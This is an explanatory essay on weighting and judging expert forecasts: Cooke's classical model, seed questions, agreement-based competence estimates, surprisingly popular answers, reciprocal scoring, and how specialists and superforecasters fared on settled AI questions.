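Judge B's ranges are a quarter as wide as Judge A's, but this barely raises B's score. Cooke designed the scores so that narrow ranges could not make up for bad calibration. Within a panel, calibration scores often differ by a factor of thousands, while informativeness usually varies by less than a factor of three.

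The cut-off makes the method a proper scoring rule, at least over a large number of questions. Cooke (2022), in *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment*, describes three ways to set it. The organiser can use a conventional level such as 0.05 or 0.01, set it so low that everyone keeps some weight, or try every possible cut-off and keep the one that gives the combined forecast the best score on the seed questions. The third way typically leaves only one or two judges with any weight.

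Finally, the organiser uses the weights to average the judges' whole distributions. Averaging their low numbers and their high numbers separately would be easier, but it can give a range that every judge thinks very unlikely. For example, if one judge is 90% sure the value is between 0 and 1 and another is 90% sure it is between 10 and 11, this method with equal weights gives a range of 5 to 6.

### What ten questions can show

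Ten seed questions are enough to separate Judge A from Judge B, but not to make much finer distinctions. If one of the five true values just below Judge A's middle numbers had landed above the top of the range, the calibration score would have dropped from 0.68 to 0.30. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, warn against reading anything into differences of this size, and add that the chi-square distribution is a poor approximation with so few questions. The weights still reflect these differences, so a judge who scores 0.68 gets more than twice the weight of an equally informative judge who scores 0.30, even though a single question can account for the gap.

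The score also ignores how close a judge's best estimate was to the truth. Hemming, Hanea and colleagues point out in *Weighting and Aggregating Expert Ecological Judgements* that a judge whose middle number was exactly right on nine questions out of ten could fail the test. An exact hit counts as falling in the interval below the middle number, so this judge would have nine true values there and a calibration score of about 0.003. This will rarely happen, but it shows that the method mainly rewards good ranges.

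### How well the weights have worked

In *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, Colson and Cooke (2017) collected 33 professional studies from 2006 to 2015, each with 4 to 21 experts and 7 to 17 seed questions. They scored each combined forecast as if it came from a single judge, multiplying its calibration by its informativeness. Performance weighting beat equal weighting in 32 of the 33 studies, and its score was on average 3.36 times as high.

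These figures overstate the gain because the same seed questions were used to set the weights and to test the result. Suppose twenty people answer ten yes-or-no questions by tossing coins. The chance that at least one person gets eight or more right is about two in three. An organiser who gave that person all the weight and tested the choice on the same ten questions would report a success rate of at least 80%, but the person would average 50% on new questions. The classical model is open to the same error, especially if the organiser also picks the cut-off that works best on the seed questions.

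Colson and Cooke therefore also calculated the weights from 80% of the seed questions and tested them on the other 20%. With ten questions, there are 45 ways to choose the eight used for the weights, and they averaged the results over all 45. On this test, performance weighting did better in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen by chance about once in a thousand times if the two methods were equally good. Its average advantage fell from 3.36 to 1.44.

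The advantage that remained came entirely from narrower ranges. Cooke and colleagues later extended the analysis to 49 studies, and performance weighting scored better in 42. Its average calibration score on the test questions was 0.43, against 0.54 for equal weighting, but it was more informative. A perfectly calibrated judge would average about 0.5, so neither method did badly. Still, performance weighting gives somewhat worse calibration in return for narrower ranges. That may be worthwhile for someone planning a budget, but for someone who has to decide whether a model could cause a disaster, a range that is too narrow is probably a worse mistake than one that is too wide.

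The cross-validation may also make performance weighting look slightly better than it is. With ten seed questions, each test uses only two. A forecast whose 90% ranges contain only 70% of true values will contain both test answers about half the time, so it often avoids any penalty for overconfidence and still gets the full reward for narrow ranges. Colson and Cooke reply that small tests weaken the calibration score equally for both methods. That is true, but a weaker calibration score also gives more weight to informativeness, on which performance weighting does better.

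Critics had found weaker evidence for performance weighting. According to Colson and Cooke, Robert Clemen was the first to ask how the method performs on questions that weren't used to set the weights. He removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights and tested them on the missing question. Performance weighting did better in 9 of the 14 studies he examined, which could easily be luck. Lin and Cheng applied the same procedure to larger collections. They found a significant advantage across 28 studies, but no significant advantage when they extended the analysis to 40.

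Cooke replies that removing one question at a time biases the test against performance weighting. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of heads, another gives it 20%, and the coin has landed heads and tails equally often. Weights based on the full record are equal, and the combined forecast is a correct 50%. If the tester removes one tail, the remaining record has an extra head, and the first expert gets four times the weight of the second. The combined forecast for tails drops to 32%, and the tester then scores it on the tail that was removed. The objection is sound, and it explains at least some of the disagreement. A milder form of the same bias must affect any test that splits up a small set of questions, including Colson and Cooke's.

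A separate team, led by Eggstaff, tried every split of the seed questions in 62 mostly older studies, and performance weighting did better in 45 of them. Overall, the evidence suggests a real but modest gain. Some caution is warranted because Cooke invented the method and co-wrote both of the main evaluations described here, though he and his co-authors have published their data.

Performance weighting also failed in some cases. In the San Diego study, one of the 33, it looked slightly better than equal weighting on the full set of seed questions but did worse in cross-validation, regardless of how many questions were used to set the weights. The gain depends mostly on whether the panel contains at least one well-calibrated expert. Performance weighting had an average advantage of 1.54 when the best expert's calibration score was above 0.05, compared with 1.14 when even the best expert scored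 lower. This could be a serious limitation for questions about new AI models, on which a whole panel may be overconfident.

### Do the differences between experts last?

Giving judges different weights assumes that some are consistently better than others. Cooke and colleagues tested this by randomly reassigning the panel's answers to each seed question among imaginary experts, 1,000 times for every panel. If experts differed only by luck, the shuffled panels should resemble the real ones. In 20 of the 49 studies, however, the real panel's average calibration score was higher than in 95% of its shuffled versions. Luck alone would have produced two or three such studies. The researchers estimate that about a fifth of the panels may have had no real differences between experts.

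This is good evidence that an expert who does well on some seed questions will do well on others from the same session. It can't show that the expert will do well on the question the organiser cares about, and neither can cross-validation. Organisers usually ask experts that question because nobody can observe the answer.

The same data suggest that asking experts for ranges matters more than weighting those ranges by performance. The usual way to get a single best estimate is to average the experts' middle numbers. Across 570 seed questions, the typical error of this method was 1.46 times that of pooling the experts' whole distributions with equal weights and taking the middle value, and 1.65 times that of doing the same with performance weights. Performance weights therefore improved on equal weights by a factor of only about 1.13, and that was on the same questions used to set the weights.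 On the ground beef question, the average of the 48 middle numbers was 533, while both pooled distributions had a middle value close to the true 200.

Hemming and colleagues tried the classical model on 58 people in eight groups who had forecast 13 quantities on the Great Barrier Reef, such as how much coral bleaching the next survey would find. Compared with equal weighting, performance weighting with the best-scoring cut-off raised the typical group's informativeness from 1.14 to about 1.6 and left its calibration score unchanged. In some groups, however, the combined best estimate was less accurate than a middling member's. The researchers conclude that nobody can count on an improvement in advance, and that seed questions are mainly useful for checking whichever method the organiser chooses.

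### Reputation

Seed questions take time to write, but a judge's reputation is not a reliable substitute. Hemming and colleagues review earlier research and report that age, experience and peers' opinions can rarely identify who will beat the group average. In their own reef forecasts, some individuals outperformed their group, but nobody could have picked them out from their credentials or personal details.

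Part of the explanation may be that professional life seldom tests this skill. About three-quarters of the 530 experts in the studies that Cooke and colleagues reviewed had calibration scores below 0.05, although all of them had passed some check of their credentials before joining a panel. A scientist can have a long career without ever stating a 90% range and finding out whether it was right. The same reasoning suggests that citation counts would be a poor guide, because they measure how much other researchers have used someone's work. This is a conjecture that a test with seed questions could settle.

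Reputation can still help an organiser decide whom to invite, since a panel needs people who know the subject. The evidence concerns differences among people already invited, and reputation seems to be a bad basis for weighting their answers.

### Weights for panels of language models

Language models can answer hundreds of seed questions without tiring, which makes them convenient subjects for testing performance weighting. In *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (July 2026), Zheng and Zhang tested panels of models on two multiple-choice exams, MMLU and the harder MMLU-Pro. Each model gave a probability for every possible answer. The researchers used 20% of the questions in each subject as seeds and the rest as targets.

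They call their method Cooke weighting, but it is simpler than the classical model, with no chi-square score and no cut-off. In its standard setting, a model's weight in a subject is proportional to

$$\exp\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\ln p_j\right),$$

where $p_j$ is the probability that the model gave to the correct answer to seed question $j$. This is the geometric mean of those probabilities, and one confident mistake can pull it down a long way. In an invented example, a model that gives the correct answer 90% on nine questions and 0.1% on the tenth has a mean of 0.46. A model that gives it 60% every time gets more weight.

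When all the models were good, the weights made little difference. With three leading models, Cooke weighting answered 88.0% of MMLU-Pro questions correctly and equal weighting 86.0%, while on MMLU a simple majority vote did slightly better than either. Adding four other models of varying ability widened the gap on MMLU-Pro, because equal weighting fell to 83.8% while Cooke weighting barely changed, at 87.8%. The best single model got 88.0%, so the panel was no more accurate for someone who already knew which model to ask. However, the panel was wrong while more than 70% sure on 1.8% of questions, compared with 3.3% for the best model.

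The researchers then added artificial bad judges that answered at random, were confidently wrong, or always chose the same option. As more were added, majority voting got worse quickly and equal weighting got worse more steadily. Cooke weighting held up because the bad judges had also done badly on the seed questions. Giving each model one overall weight for all subjects worked nearly as well, since these judges were bad at every subject.

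Separate weights for each subject mattered more when judges' competence varied by subject. In one experiment, the panel consisted of three real models and five artificial judges that were generally reliable but confidently wrong about economics. Equal weighting got 67% of the economics questions right, one overall weight per judge got 85%, and Cooke weighting got 89%. When judges are specialists, one overall weight per judge can be worse than equal weighting. In another experiment, where the artificial judges were accurate in one subject and unreliable elsewhere, one overall weight per judge got 89.4% of all questions right, compared with 92.6% for equal weighting and 94.2% for Cooke weighting.

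Separate weights for each subject need more seed questions. With five per subject, Cooke weighting was less accurate on the seven-model panel than a single overall weight per model (85.9% against 86.5%), but with fifty it was more accurate (87.4% against 86.8%). Organisers of human panels face the same choice with far fewer questions. If they divide fifteen seed questions among five kinds of safety question, they will have three for each, which is too few to measure accuracy reliably.

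These exams are also an unusually easy test of the method. The seed and target questions come from the same source, and every question has an agreed answer. The bad judges did as badly on the seed questions as on the target questions, unlike a company that slants its answer only when a launch depends on it.

### Seed questions for AI safety

Hanea and Nane sort seed questions by subject and by timing. The best ones ask for a prediction in the same field as the target question. For example, if the target question is how many European children will be unvaccinated in 2030, the organiser can ask experts in November to predict figures that the World Health Organization will publish in December. A question about the past in the same field, or a prediction in a neighbouring field, is acceptable. A question about the past in a neighbouring field is a last resort.

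Seed questions should also have the same form as the target question, because skill at one kind of estimate may not carry over to another. Hanea and Nane mention studies in which experts who were good at giving ranges for single quantities tended to be worse at judging how quantities depend on each other. Seed questions should make experts reason about uncertainty rather than recall a fact. Hanea and Nane recommend using at least 15, instead of the traditional eight to ten, if the panel has time. Hemming and colleagues recommend having at least two people who know the field check the questions.

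Suppose the target question is how many British firms will lose money next year to criminals who use a newly released model. This is a question about harm in the world. Benchmark scores, the results of trials and the outcomes of past incidents could all supply seed questions for it, and they differ a good deal in how close they come. (Cooke's method has apparently not had a published test on such a question, so what follows applies the general criteria.)

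In a benchmark forecast, a judge predicts, for example, what share of attempts the next model will complete on a simulated company network. Such questions are plentiful, require real predictions, and are answered within weeks. But they test whether a judge can anticipate what models will be able to do. Someone could be excellent at this and know nothing about how criminals choose targets or how well firms keep their backups, so for the target question, benchmark forecasts are predictions in a neighbouring field. They would be close to ideal if the target question were what the next model can do, but even then there would be two problems. A developer already knows its own unpublished scores, so a question about them would measure access instead of competence. And once models score nearly 100% on a test, anyone can guess the next result.

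Trial results are closer to real attacks. In a trial, researchers give some people access to a model and others only ordinary tools, and compare how many complete a task. The difference is the model's *uplift*. A judge who can predict uplift before the researchers publish it must understand where people get stuck and how much a model helps them, which matters for real attacks too. The participants are still volunteers with a set task and no fear of arrest. The bigger difficulty is that trials are slow and expensive, so there are few to ask about. An organiser could take ten questions from one trial by asking about ten different steps, but the answers would tend to be correlated. If the participants turned out to be more skilled than expected, a judge might be wrong on all ten for the same reason. The calibration score treats the questions as independent, so it would count this single mistake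 as ten.

Incident outcomes are closest to the target, since they involve real criminals and real firms. The organiser could ask how many machines an intruder reached, how long the firm took to notice, or how much the repairs cost. Unpublished cases are more useful than famous ones, which judges will remember. Hanea and Nane suggest confidential reports of salmonella outbreaks as a source of seed questions, and insurers or government agencies could perhaps supply similar reports of computer break-ins. However, investigators often can't tell whether an attacker used a particular model, and firms never report some attacks. The reports also cover only attacks that succeeded, so a judge could learn to estimate how bad a successful attack will be without being any good at estimating how many will succeed.

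The best source of seed questions therefore depends on the target question. An organiser who always uses the most plentiful source will end up with benchmark forecasts for every target, and it would be a mistake to apply the resulting weights to questions about harm, even if they look precise. If only a few seed questions are close to the target, it seems more sensible to use them to identify grossly overconfident judges, like Judge B, than to calculate exact weights.

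There are no seed questions about catastrophes themselves, and a short test on milder events reveals little about how well a judge estimates very small probabilities. Suppose a judge gives each of twenty independent accidents a 1 in 1,000 chance, and none of them happens. Even if the true chance of each were ten times higher, at 1 in 100, there would be an 82% probability of seeing no accidents.

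## Estimating competence when no answers are available

Governments and companies often have to act on a safety claim years before anyone can know whether it was true. Seed questions help only if some of their answers become known in time, which may not happen for the most serious dangers. The organiser then has to rely on indirect evidence of the judges' competence.

### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

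In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a layperson can choose between two experts who contradict each other without first becoming an expert. He listed five things that could help: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, ratings and credentials, signs of bias, and past track records.

In 2022, 80 superforecasters (generalists with a measured record of unusual accuracy) and 89 experts spent four months estimating dangers to humanity, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the experts were more pessimistic, especially about the long-run danger from AI. Suppose an official with no background in AI has to decide which group to believe.

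The official could start with the arguments. Goldman thinks a layperson can seldom judge an expert's argument directly, because only another expert can check many of its premises. But a layperson can notice when one side answers every objection and the other doesn't, which is some evidence that the first side knows more. Quick and fluent replies are weaker evidence, because a coached witness can produce them too. In the tournament, neither group changed the other's views much, despite incentives to share their best arguments. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues suspect that participants were looking for evidence to confirm what they already thought. If so, the failure to persuade is weak evidence about the quality of the arguments and doesn't help the official decide whom to trust.

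Counting the experts on each side is only useful if they reached their views at least partly independently. Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Suppose expert X has said that a system is safe, and expert Y then says the same. The likelihood ratio of Y's verdict, given X's, is

$$\frac{P(Y\text{ says "safe"} \mid X\text{ said "safe" and the system is safe})}{P(Y\text{ says "safe"} \mid X\text{ said "safe" and the system is unsafe})}.$$

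If Y repeats X's opinion 80% of the time whether or not X is right, the likelihood ratio is 1 and Y's agreement adds no evidence. If Y reruns the tests, and would confirm a correct verdict 90% of the time but a mistaken one only 30% of the time (invented numbers), the ratio is 3. Y can also add evidence without separate data by checking X's reasons for flaws that X missed.

AI specialists read many of the same papers, and people who already fear AI are probably more likely to specialise in its dangers. Superforecasters tend to share methods too. The official would therefore need to know how each group's members formed their views, which a head count doesn't show.

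Goldman treats credentials as another form of agreement, because established experts certify newcomers who have learned the methods and facts those experts consider fundamental. If a field's methods are bad at predicting catastrophes, its qualifications won't reveal this. "Superforecaster" is an unusual credential because people earn it through measured accuracy, but only on questions that somebody could check fairly soon.

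Experts' interests can matter a great deal. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of studies funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Part of the gap could be innocent, for example if companies paid to study only their more promising drugs. In the tournament dispute, though, interests could favour either conclusion. A specialist's funding may depend on the danger seeming serious, while somebody who works for an AI company may gain if it seems small. Evidence about interests is more useful when a developer calls its own model safe and an evaluator with nothing to gain disagrees.

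Goldman thinks track records may be the best of the five kinds of evidence. A layperson cannot check today whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day can. Someone who repeatedly predicts such things correctly probably has real expertise. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups did about equally well overall on 38 questions with answers by mid-2025, so their track records do not favour either group.

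None of the five settles this dispute. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* argues more generally for giving up Goldman's problem. That seems too strong, since some disputes are easier than this one. If one side has copied its opinion or has an obvious financial interest, a layperson can often find out.

### Competence from agreement

If several judges have answered many of the same questions, their pattern of agreement can reveal how competent each judge is, even if nobody knows any of the correct answers. In *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety*, Corrada-Emmanuel (2025) credits Dawid and Skene with first addressing this problem in 1979, for doctors whose diagnoses nobody could check.

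Suppose judges A, B and C have each called the same large set of systems "safe" or "unsafe". (The numbers in this example are invented.) A and B agree on 74% of the systems, A and C also agree on 74%, and B and C agree on 68%. Two judges agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their errors are independent, judges with competences $p_i$ and $p_j$ therefore agree with probability

$$a_{ij} = p_i p_j + (1-p_i)(1-p_j).$$

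This becomes simpler if $e_i = 2p_i - 1$ stands for how much better a judge is than a coin toss, so that a guesser has $e = 0$ and a perfect judge has $e = 1$. Then $2a_{ij} - 1 = e_i e_j$, and the three agreement rates give

$$e_A e_B = 0.48, \qquad e_A e_C = 0.48, \qquad e_B e_C = 0.36.$$

Multiplying the first two equations and dividing by the third leaves $e_A^2 = 0.64$. So $e_A$ is 0.8 and A's competence is 0.9. The other equations then give B and C a competence of 0.8 each.

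Besides independence, the calculation assumes that the judges are better than chance, because competences of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2 would produce the same agreement as 0.9, 0.8 and 0.8. It also assumes that each judge recognises safe and unsafe systems equally well. Two reviewers who call everything "safe" agree every time, so the formula would give them perfect scores. The organiser can catch such reviewers if the set contains as many safe systems as unsafe ones, because a judge who recognises both equally well should then say "safe" about half the time.

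Dawid and Skene's full method estimates misses and false alarms separately. The organiser starts by guessing every answer, for example by majority vote, and estimates each judge's error rates as if those guesses were correct. The organiser then uses the error rates to decide how much to trust each verdict, makes better guesses, and repeats the two steps until the estimates stop changing.

The most dangerous assumption is that errors are independent. Suppose B and C share some mistakes, perhaps because they use the same faulty test, while A's errors remain independent of theirs. B and C are each still right 80% of the time, but they are both wrong on 10% of the systems instead of 4%, which raises their agreement from 68% to 80%.

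| | Independent errors | B and C share mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| A agrees with B, and with C | 74% | 74% |
| B agrees with C | 68% | 80% |
| Estimated competence of A | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Estimated competence of B and C | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| True competence of A | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| True competence of B and C | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The calculation now ranks the best judge last and greatly overstates the probability that the combined verdict is right. When B and C both contradict A, the log-odds rule with these estimates gives a 94% probability that B and C are right. Across all cases, B and C both contradict A correctly 7% of the time and wrongly 9% of the time, so the true probability is 44% and the organiser should side with A.

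The organiser couldn't detect linked errors from the three agreement rates alone, because three competences can fit three rates exactly. A fourth judge would help. If judge D had a competence of 0.8 and made independent errors, a calculation from A, B and D would give A a competence of 0.90, while one from A, B and C would give 0.81. The conflict would show that some judges' errors were linked, but not which judges', because the same six agreement rates would also fit a case where A and D share mistakes and B and C don't. To tell these cases apart, the organiser has to find out which judges used the same test or read the same report.

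The method also needs many shared questions. With 100 systems, an agreement rate can easily be off by four percentage points by chance. If B and C agreed on 72% instead of 68%, A's estimated competence would fall from 0.90 to 0.86, and if they agreed on 64%, it would rise to 0.95. Evaluators could collect enough verdicts by having several people grade the same thousand chatbot answers as dangerous or harmless. Too few frontier models have been released to collect enough verdicts on whether to release one.

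### What disagreement can prove

Even without assuming that the judges are independent, an organiser can prove that at least one of them is wrong when two give different answers to the same question. Corrada-Emmanuel builds a system of logic on this point by working out which combinations of scores the judges could have, given their answers.

A and B from the example above disagree on 26 systems in every 100. One of them is wrong each time, so at least one of them made 13 or more mistakes and is right at most 87% of the time. With all three judges, the original agreement rates imply a split verdict on 42 systems in every 100. Each split contains at least one mistake, so the judges' average competence is at most 86%, and it is actually 83%. If B and C share mistakes, the same reasoning gives a limit of 88%, which is still correct, but the competences calculated from agreement are wrong.

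Corrada-Emmanuel also gets results from simple totals, without matching the judges' answers question by question. Suppose a judge labels four of ten items "safe" and six "unsafe", and only one of the "unsafe" labels is correct. The other five items labeled "unsafe" are then safe. If seven of the ten items are safe, the remaining two must be among the four labeled "safe", so exactly two of those labels are correct. Of the 286 possible scorecards for a ten-item test, only 35 fit a judge who gave four "safe" labels and six "unsafe" ones.

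Corrada-Emmanuel tried this on 25 comparisons from MT-Bench, a collection of chatbot answers. For each comparison, a grader chooses one of three labels: the first answer is better, the second is better, or they tie. One grader was the language model GPT-4 and the other was the panel of researchers who created the collection. GPT-4 called far fewer ties than the researchers. The correct labels could be divided among the three types in 351 ways, and in none of them could both graders be more than 46% right on every label. A company that required at least 50% on each label would therefore know that at least one grader had failed, even without knowing any of the correct answers, but it would not know which one or how badly. When Corrada-Emmanuel compared GPT-4 with a majority of human experts, it scored much lower than 46% on ties.

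He compares the result to a smoke alarm. The alarm cannot go off when judges agree on a wrong answer, because judges who agree could have any score from zero to perfect. It can go off when no judge has made a mistake, if the question has no correct answer or the judges were measuring different things, as AISI and Irregular may have been when they tested GPT-6.2 Astra's hacking skill.

Corrada-Emmanuel suggests that researchers who base an answer key on disagreeing experts should report what the disagreement implies about the experts' accuracy. The human experts on MT-Bench agree about 80% of the time, and two experts with that rate of agreement can't both be right more than about 90% of the time. An AI system that matched them perfectly would repeat their mistakes.

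### The surprisingly popular answer

A few judges sometimes know something that the majority doesn't. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) looks for such people by asking everyone what they think the answer is and how many others will agree with them. The group then chooses the answer that gets more votes than people predicted.

Their example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, because it is a large and famous city. The minority who say no tend to know that the capital is Harrisburg, and expect most people to get it wrong. Suppose 60% of people would say yes if Philadelphia were not the capital, and 90% would say yes if it were. People who know these rates but are unsure of the answer will predict that between 60% and 90% will say yes. In fact 60% say yes, so "no", the correct answer, gets more votes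 than predicted. Weighting votes by confidence would not have worked, because people on both sides were about equally sure.

Prelec and colleagues tested the method on 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks. It made 21% fewer errors than majority voting overall, with 48% fewer on state capitals but only 14% fewer on general knowledge. The method can correct mistakes such as underpricing expensive art. Expensive paintings are rare, so people who don't recognise one sensibly guess that it is cheap. When an artwork was worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30% chance of pricing it above $30,000, but a majority of professionals did so only 10% of the time. The surprisingly popular method accepted the higher price when about a quarter of them voted for it.

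Something similar could happen on a safety panel, because most models so far have not caused a disaster and a reviewer with no special information will sensibly guess that the next one won't either. Suppose 14 of 20 reviewers say that a model's safeguards will hold, but the reviewers predicted, on average, that 17 would say so. Six reviewers then say the safeguards won't hold, twice as many as predicted, perhaps because those six have found a way past the safeguards and know that the others haven't.

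But the six reviewers might instead share a mistaken theory and know that outsiders reject it. The votes and predictions could be the same, and the method would choose the wrong answer. Prelec and colleagues prove that it selects the best answer given the available evidence, but their proof assumes that everyone starts from shared information and reasons correctly from it. A surprisingly popular answer is therefore a good reason to ask the minority what they know before accepting their view. Small panels are also a problem because each of four reviewers casts 25% of the vote.

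### Reciprocal scoring

Forecasters work harder and more honestly when they expect to be scored, but some questions, such as how many lives a six-month delay in releasing a model would save, may never have a checkable answer. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes scoring forecasters against each other instead. The organiser recruits forecasters with good records, divides them into two separate groups, and pays each person according to how close they come to the other group's median forecast. A forecaster who expects the other group to work carefully should try to find the correct answer, because that is the answer careful people are most likely to give.

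In a randomised experiment on questions whose answers later became known, forecasters under reciprocal scoring were as accurate as forecasters scored against the real outcomes. Both groups did better than a control group that did not expect to be scored. Superforecasters then used the method to rank 13 US government policies by their effect on deaths from COVID-19. The ranking seemed sensible in hindsight, but this is much weaker evidence because nobody can observe how many people would have died under a policy that the government didn't adopt.

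The method can fail if people settle on an easy answer. Three forecasters might be asked how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and win a prize only if they all give the same number. They could all do serious research and answer 500 million, or all answer zero without doing any. In either case, nobody gains by changing their answer alone. The researchers show that the lazy outcome disappears if everyone knows that at least one forecaster will always do the research, and if they all expect careful research to lead to the same number.

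Secret information is harder to deal with. A forecaster who knows something that the other group doesn't will score better by ignoring it. Karger, Monrad and colleagues recommend large groups, so that somebody else will probably find the same information. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding it, the chance that all of them miss it is $0.9^{50}$, or about 0.5%. Large groups help with an obscure article in a foreign language, but not with a developer's unpublished test results, which outsiders have almost no chance of finding. An employee who had seen an alarming result would still score better by forecasting as if they hadn't.

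*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) argues for applying reciprocal scoring to the long-range dangers that ordinary scoring can't cover, and the 2022 tournament did so. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the participants who best predicted other people's views gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction for every source of danger.

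The lower risk estimates given by people who predict others' views well may not reflect better judgment about the risk. There is some evidence that such people are also more accurate on short-range questions, but nobody knows whether this extends to questions about the distant future. A simpler explanation is that people tend to assume others think as they do, which helps those with low estimates and hurts those with high ones when the group's typical estimate is low. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the median estimate is 1%. Someone who believes 1% and expects others to agree predicts the median exactly, while someone who believes 20% and guesses that others will say 10% is off by nine percentage points. Neither score depends on the true risk.

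Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues found that people who were strongly worried about AI overestimated other participants' long-range forecasts of AI risk. That question had a known answer, so the mistake counts a little against their judgement, but it is weak evidence about AI itself. Participants who gave high estimates for AI risk also tended to give high ones for biological and nuclear risks, so part of the disagreement may come from a general habit of giving high or low numbers.

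### Coherence

An organiser can also check whether one judge's answers are consistent with each other. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) asked nine computer security specialists how much AI would help criminals carry out a ransomware attack, in which the criminals lock a firm's files and demand payment. Each expert was then scored on *coherence to consensus*, the correlation between how wide their ranges are and how far their best guesses are from the group's average. The idea is that experts who disagree with equally informed colleagues on a question should be less sure of their answer, and so give a wider range. A correlation of 1 would mean that the expert always followed this pattern, and 0 that they didn't follow it at all. The nine experts' scores ranged from 0.08 to 0.8, with an average of 0.38.

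The researchers point out that this does not measure accuracy, because all nine experts might be far from the truth. The measure is also unfair to anyone with better information than the rest. A specialist who has seen a real attack of this kind should give a narrow range even if it is far from the average, but would get a low score for it. Prelec and colleagues' method could give the same person extra influence. Asking the experts to predict each other's answers would help to distinguish a well-informed outlier from a mistaken one, since a well-informed outlier usually knows that the others will disagree.

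Murray and colleagues also noticed two odd sets of answers. One expert's figure for attackers with AI was three times lower than the starting figure supplied for attackers without it. AI could hardly make attackers that much less effective, so the expert had probably overlooked the starting figure. Another expert gave the same estimate however difficult the tasks the AI could complete, although the general pattern was that more capable AI helps attackers more. These answers may have been careless, but they don't contradict each other, because an expert could reasonably think that the tasks had no bearing on that part of an attack.

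The researchers specified that an AI able to do a hard task could also do all the easier ones, so a lower risk estimate for a more capable AI would have been a contradiction. The human experts' estimates of total risk never fell as capability rose, but those from a language model prompted to play five different security experts sometimes did. The five simulated experts also agreed more than the human experts did. They were all the same model with different instructions, so their agreement is not much better as evidence than that of Goldman's guru and his followers.

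A contradiction proves that at least one of an expert's answers is wrong, but consistent answers can all be wrong too. In an invented example, one expert puts the chance of a serious AI-assisted attack at 40% within one year and 25% within two. Those numbers can't both be right, since any attack in the first year also falls within two. Another expert says 1% and 2%, which is consistent. If the true figures were 30% and 50%, the first expert would be much closer on both. Giving the second expert more weight for being consistent would therefore be a mistake. The organiser would do better to show the first expert the contradiction and ask for new answers.

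## How specialists and forecasters have done on AI questions since settled

A few forecasts about AI can now be checked against outcomes, so we can see who was right instead of inferring competence from agreement or consistency. The record is short and consists mainly of one tournament and one laboratory trial, both of which compared specialists with skilled forecasters.

The second group, the superforecasters, earned that title by forecasting geopolitics rather than AI. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that most of them finished in the top 2% for accuracy in one year of a tournament funded by a US intelligence research agency, and that the rest did very well on a public forecasting site.

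### The 2022 tournament

Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate on the 38 of 172 questions in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament that had answers by mid-2025. Those questions covered biological and nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI, and the comparison counts experts' answers only in their own field. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, the organisers report that the most and least accurate groups among the 169 participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a gap that chance could easily produce.

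Combining forecasts improved accuracy much more than choosing between the groups. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. If individual scores follow a bell curve, that is the difference between ranking 50th and 16th out of 100. An organiser who knew in advance which group would do best, and used only its forecasts, would have gained less than a fifth as much. Some knowledge or skill did help, since educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which would rank them around 97th.

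Individual participants were still less accurate than two very simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. The median forecast may have beaten the first rule, though the evidence is weak, and there is no sign that it beat the second. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events, which did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. A rule that always predicts no disaster will be right until the first disaster, so these results are no reason to rely on such a rule when judging a new AI model. But anyone who claims skill at forecasting AI benchmarks should be able to beat a simple trend line.

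Metaculus, a forecasting website, has reported that its users' combined forecasts on settled AI questions clearly beat naive baselines. On yes-or-no questions, the margin looks modest. The forecasts' Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for yes and 0 for no), was 0.207. Answering 50% to every question would score 0.25. A calibrated forecaster who always said either 71% or 29% would score 0.207.

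Both groups in the tournament underestimated AI progress. Language models did much better than most participants predicted on the benchmarks MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU and QuALITY (questions about long texts). In July 2025, AI systems also reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The table shows the probability each group had assigned to these results.

| Result | Specialists | Superforecasters | Ratio |
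|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% | |

Multiplying the four ratios gives odds of about 65 to 1 in favour of the specialists, but this overstates the evidence because it treats the questions as independent. All four depended on how fast language models improved, so they were closer to four measurements of one surprise, and the evidence favours the specialists by something like 2 or 4 to 1. The specialists did not foresee the Olympiad result either, giving it less than one chance in ten.

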